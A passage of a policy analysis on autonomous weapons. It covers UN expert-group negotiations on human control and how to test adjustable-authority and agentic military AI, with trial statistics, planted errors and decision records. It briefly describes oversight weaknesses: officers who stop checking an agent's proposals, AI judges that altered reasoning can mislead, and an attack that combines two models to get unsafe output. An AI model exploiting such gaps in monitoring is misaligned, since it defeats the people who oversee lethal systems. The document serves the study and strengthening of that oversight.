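The July 2024 draft would have gone further, extending the description to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", a sentence that Article 36 (2024) welcomed. This might have covered some systems in which an officer approves whatever appears on the screen. The sentence isn't in the December 2025 draft. It would have been hard to apply, since an inspector would have to establish how much thought each approval involved. Human Rights Watch's *statement to ccw gge consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also objected to the deletion of a requirement that effects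 be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The organisation wanted a ban on systems that inherently lack human control, because the draft called for control without prohibiting weapons that have none.

### Control and human judgement

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that several states cared a great deal about the order of the words. Israel supported the change because the original could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version.

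Britain also supported the change. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only part of the control that armed forces need. In the British view, people must make the judgements the law requires and give effect to them through measures that apply to the system, its users and its surroundings, such as a limit on where a weapon can fly. This position permits adjustable authority, including control that people exercise entirely beforehand. It concerned autonomous weapons and set no conditions for decision support.

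Turkey, another NATO member, stated more explicitly for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. On that reading, a commander could approve in advance an automatic switch to the veto setting.

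Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That is true of a single interception, and nobody could have intervened in each shot at the six missiles. The objection is less convincing for the whole night, because the officer could have restored approval at any time in the eight minutes after the last missile. A rule could require a chance to intervene whenever there is time.

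The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a middle position. Its delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC wanted the draft to restore the limit on the number of engagements and to make all the listed measures mandatory. Canada replied that states should choose among the measures according to the context. This disagreement matters more than the order of the words, because an army that can choose may omit a measure that would have prevented an attack.

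The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is its most helpful feature for systems that can switch between levels. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair recorded that the definition covers a weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The airbase system would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even while an officer has to approve each shot. If it did not, the rules might apply at 02:11 but not at 02:09. The ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the July draft workable and urged states not to narrow it.

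The chair also explained what counts as a human choosing the targets. Officers who identify a particular formation of tanks have chosen a specific group, but if they tell the system to attack any tank in the valley, the system is still selecting targets and the definition still covers it. This distinction is a useful test for a commander's intent, which often specifies a kind of target and leaves the rest open.

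### The November conference

The group's report set out non-binding elements for a possible agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

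States met in Geneva to decide whether to do that, but on 21 November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist reports that they instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but the mandate required consensus, so a single determined opponent was enough to block it.

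The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs AI weapons, and at a preparatory meeting in September it had said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", which is why the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Turkey had also said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement. China supported further work by consensus.

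A voluntary text could still influence the design of adjustable systems, because armies often buy the same equipment and train together. If NATO members agreed that no system may raise its own authority without a human decision, manufacturers would have a strong reason to build in that limit. But the drafting will follow the same consensus rule, so Russia and the United States can remove any measure they dislike.

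Even a binding version would probably leave out most decision support, since the group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a separate UN forum that now discusses military uses of AI more broadly. The relevant international rules for an officer who approves a list of targets in 20 seconds are still those of the 1977 Protocol.

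## How can an adjustable scheme be tested before and during use?

Lawyers can sensibly approve a range of settings in advance, such as any hold of up to three minutes, only if somebody has tested the system and its crew across that range. These tests are expensive because each setting gives the crew a different job.

Suppose a system has the four stages of gathering, analysis, decision and action, with five levels of automation at each. It then has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 settings. It could switch from each setting to any of the other 624, for a total of 390,000 possible switches. Testing each setting separately isn't enough, because the order of events matters. At the hypothetical airbase, the veto setting worked well during the raid but failed eight minutes after it.

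Designers can reduce these numbers by allowing fewer changes. If only one stage may change at a time, and only by one level, 4,000 switches between settings remain. The airbase has two settings and two switches. Testers can also use a sample, since 25 well-chosen settings can cover every pairing of levels at any two stages. But this only finds faults that two factors cause together, and the airbase failure required three: a leftover veto setting, a slow friendly aircraft and an officer on the telephone.

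### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

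To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, with no other failures. At 1,000 targets a day, a system that fails once in 1,000 cases still fails about once a day.

Repeating this for all 625 settings would take about 1.9 million trials, and for all 390,000 switches about 1.2 billion. Software alone can run many trials overnight, but a trial with a crew can go only as fast as the crew works. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 trials for a single setting would take 500 hours.

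The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the system either always passes a scenario or always fails it, they learn about as much as they would from 100 trials. That can support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 0.1%. The mix of cases also matters, as Patriot crews found in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

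### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods work for AI agents, meaning AI models with memory and tools that pursue a goal over many steps and may pass tasks to other agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system being tested. They argue that all eight hold less well for agents. An agent could therefore pass every required test without the results reliably predicting its behaviour in the field.

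They sort the assumptions into four groups and illustrate them with invented command scenarios.

Specifiability is whether testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what information it will receive and what it will connect to. In one scenario, an agent proposes two moves. A maintenance unit would change support areas, and the unit screening the main attack would leave an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" and tries only one could easily miss the dangerous case. A written authority level has the same problem, because permission to "reassign units" covers both moves.

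A system is stable if repeated trials give comparable results, earlier test results still apply and its goal stays the same. In one example, an agent maintains a picture of the surrounding sea for a group of ships. At each change of watch, it passes on its own inferences mixed with observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The inferences accumulate and affect what the agent does next, but nothing triggers a new test because nobody has installed new software.

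Composability is the degree to which tests of a system's parts predict how the whole system behaves. In one example, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when a fourth agent combines them. Staff officers who used to coordinate such plans in person might have noticed the mismatch. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

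Supervisability is a person's ability to understand the system, notice trouble and intervene in time. In the last scenario, an agent proposes new tasks for units as fast as it can produce them, regardless of how many officers are available to check the proposals, so approval becomes a formality. The approval rate can't show whether this has happened, because it rises both when the software improves and when officers stop checking.

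Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as a problem but don't assess how to test it. That assessment requires experiments with people, which their review didn't cover. It also requires a stable baseline for the agent's performance, because judging whether officers trust the agent to the right degree depends on knowing how well it performs. They call this missing assessment the largest gap, and it is also the gap that matters most for adjustable authority.

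Their argument rests mostly on reasoning about how agents work, and they ran no tests. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. But the stability problem seems hard to dispute, and adjustable authority adds to it because the authority setting can also be changed without changing the software.

### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues think testers can't support a broad claim such as "this system is safe", but may be able to support narrower ones as the methods mature.

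One claim to test is that the system works for a bounded mission, meaning one stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle, then test samples from that range. War is harder to bound because an enemy will look for conditions outside the declared range.

Another property to check is that the system obeys limits enforced while it runs. A checking program sits between the AI and its tools and blocks any action that breaks a written rule, such as "send no fire order at level 5 without a recorded approval". This suits adjustable authority well because a second program could check such a simple rule across all 390,000 switches in six and a half minutes, at a thousandth of a second each. These checks wouldn't have saved the transport plane, though, because the airbase system followed its rules. Richard and colleagues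 also warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for this kind of proof.

Testers can also measure how much the system varies between runs by giving it the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose a planning agent recommends a strike in 12 of 100 runs, and in 19 of 100 a month later. The gap could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 120 and 190 out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and somebody should find out what changed.

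For all three claims, testers need to check the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since an agent can take an unsafe action on the way to an acceptable plan. There are too many steps for people to read, so testers may use another AI to judge them. That AI needs testing too, because in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

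### Testing the officer and the software together

American test rules already cover part of how people use AI systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what an AI system will do and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. In July 2026 the official index, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2024 version with no changes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so neither document covers a language model that ranks targets for an officer.

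Another Department of Defense guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), partly fills this gap by treating calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical areas to test. But according to the guidebook on autonomous systems, the Pentagon's measures for such teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also describes the problem as harder when the team's needs change during an operation, which is when adjustable authority is supposed to help.

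A good test of the human and AI together would start with planted errors, because people's impressions of their own performance are unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on non-military tasks. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A headquarters that measured only speed and confidence would have judged this display a success.

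Planted errors should be rare, as real ones are, or reviewers will be unusually alert. Including so few errors makes the test long. If 5% of cases contain an error, 50 errors require 1,000 cases, or 20 hours of work at 1.2 minutes each. An officer who catches 45 of the 50 has a true detection rate between about 78% and 97%. The errors should also differ in kind, for example a wrong label, an outdated record, or a correct target with a bus beside it.

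Planted errors can also help explain why approval rates rise. If officers approve more of the real recommendations but still catch the planted errors, the software has probably improved. If they approve more and miss the planted errors too, they have probably stopped checking. During real operations, a later step in the chain must block any planted target so that nobody can fire at it.

The test also needs forced handovers, in which testers unexpectedly return a task to the officer with 60, 30 or 15 seconds left and measure whether the officer can understand the situation in time. Testers would also change the authority level without warning and ask, "What happens if you do nothing?", because an officer who answers wrongly doesn't have a usable veto.

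The test workload also has to be realistic, with the night shift, the ringing telephone and the expected number of targets. For the airbase, testers would simulate a raid, wait eight minutes and then send in a slow aircraft with a dead radio.

*READY or Not* (2026), which deals with business software, evaluates the human and the AI as one system under a stated oversight policy. Under its method, evaluators either measure how often reviewers succeed or state that the figure is an assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports one of its results, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of cases from one and 29.6% from the other to reach the same 76% reliability. At 1,000 targets a day, that would be 96 extra reviews a day. A reliability of 76% is far too low for approving strikes, but the result is a good reason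 not to estimate staffing from accuracy alone.

A common standard would make such tests easier to compare. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is working on one, and its *Proposed Standard* (2025) would cover whether people notice and react properly when the AI is wrong.

### What a decision record should hold

Tests and investigations both depend on records. The table shows what a useful record of the airbase's last shot might contain.

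| Entry | Shot at 02:21 |
| --- | --- |
| Authority level and meaning of silence | Veto setting; silence counts as consent |
| Who or what set the level, and until when | Software rule at 02:10; ends at 02:28 |
| What the software reported | "Cruise missile", four minutes from the base |
| What the officer's screen showed, and for how long | The alert, for ten seconds; flight schedule not opened |
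| What the officer did | Nothing |
| What the system did | Fired when the ten seconds ran out |

Even a record this full has limits, because an alert can be on a screen for ten seconds without anyone looking at it. But over many cases, such records would let auditors calculate the responsibility score, count how often officers reject a recommendation, and read their reasons for doing so.

A civilian laboratory has already tried records of this kind. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, noticed and fixed each error in three experiments. The lead AI agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48%. The human often caught problems that took scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results to notice, but rarely fixed them. The human also made mistakes, such as stating that the team had collected no data when the files were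 already on disk. A headquarters with similar records could learn which errors its officers are good at catching and design their job around those.

### When test evidence expires

Testing before use can't cover everything a flexible agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions such an agent could take, so people have to supervise it while it works. Richard and colleagues similarly say that somebody must keep renewing the decision to field an agent, with stated conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid.

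The simplest condition for a new test is a calendar date. Others would be a new model, a new data feed, another agent joining the team, or behaviour outside the variation that testers measured. To detect gradual change, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified and running a sample of live cases through both versions. If the two versions disagree more and more, the fielded system has changed. How much disagreement should require a new test is still an open question.

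The 2024 manual already requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting after fielding, and test organisations to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version or a safer mode. A ship under missile attack can't simply go back to human approval, so its crew needs the system retested before the old test results expire.

American policy is moving toward faster deployment, which would leave less time for this testing. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs officials to arrange for the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Faster deployment is reasonable in some respects, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes and the memorandum also calls for quick feedback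 from users. But five crews working eight hours a day would need about 12 days to run 3,000 ten-minute trials of one setting, so they could test only two settings in those 30 days. User feedback is also a poor substitute for tests with planted errors, because users can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

Someone has to be responsible for the uncertainty that remains after testing. Richard and colleagues call for this responsibility to be assigned, but leave the decision to field a system to an authority outside the test organisation. That authority seems the right one to take responsibility for untested conditions, because it can withdraw the system. A commander who chooses a setting outside the tested range should be responsible for that choice. If the waiver board drops a test of handovers, its members should sign for the risk the test would have measured and set an end date for the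 waiver. Otherwise the risk falls to the duty officer, who had no say in the decision.
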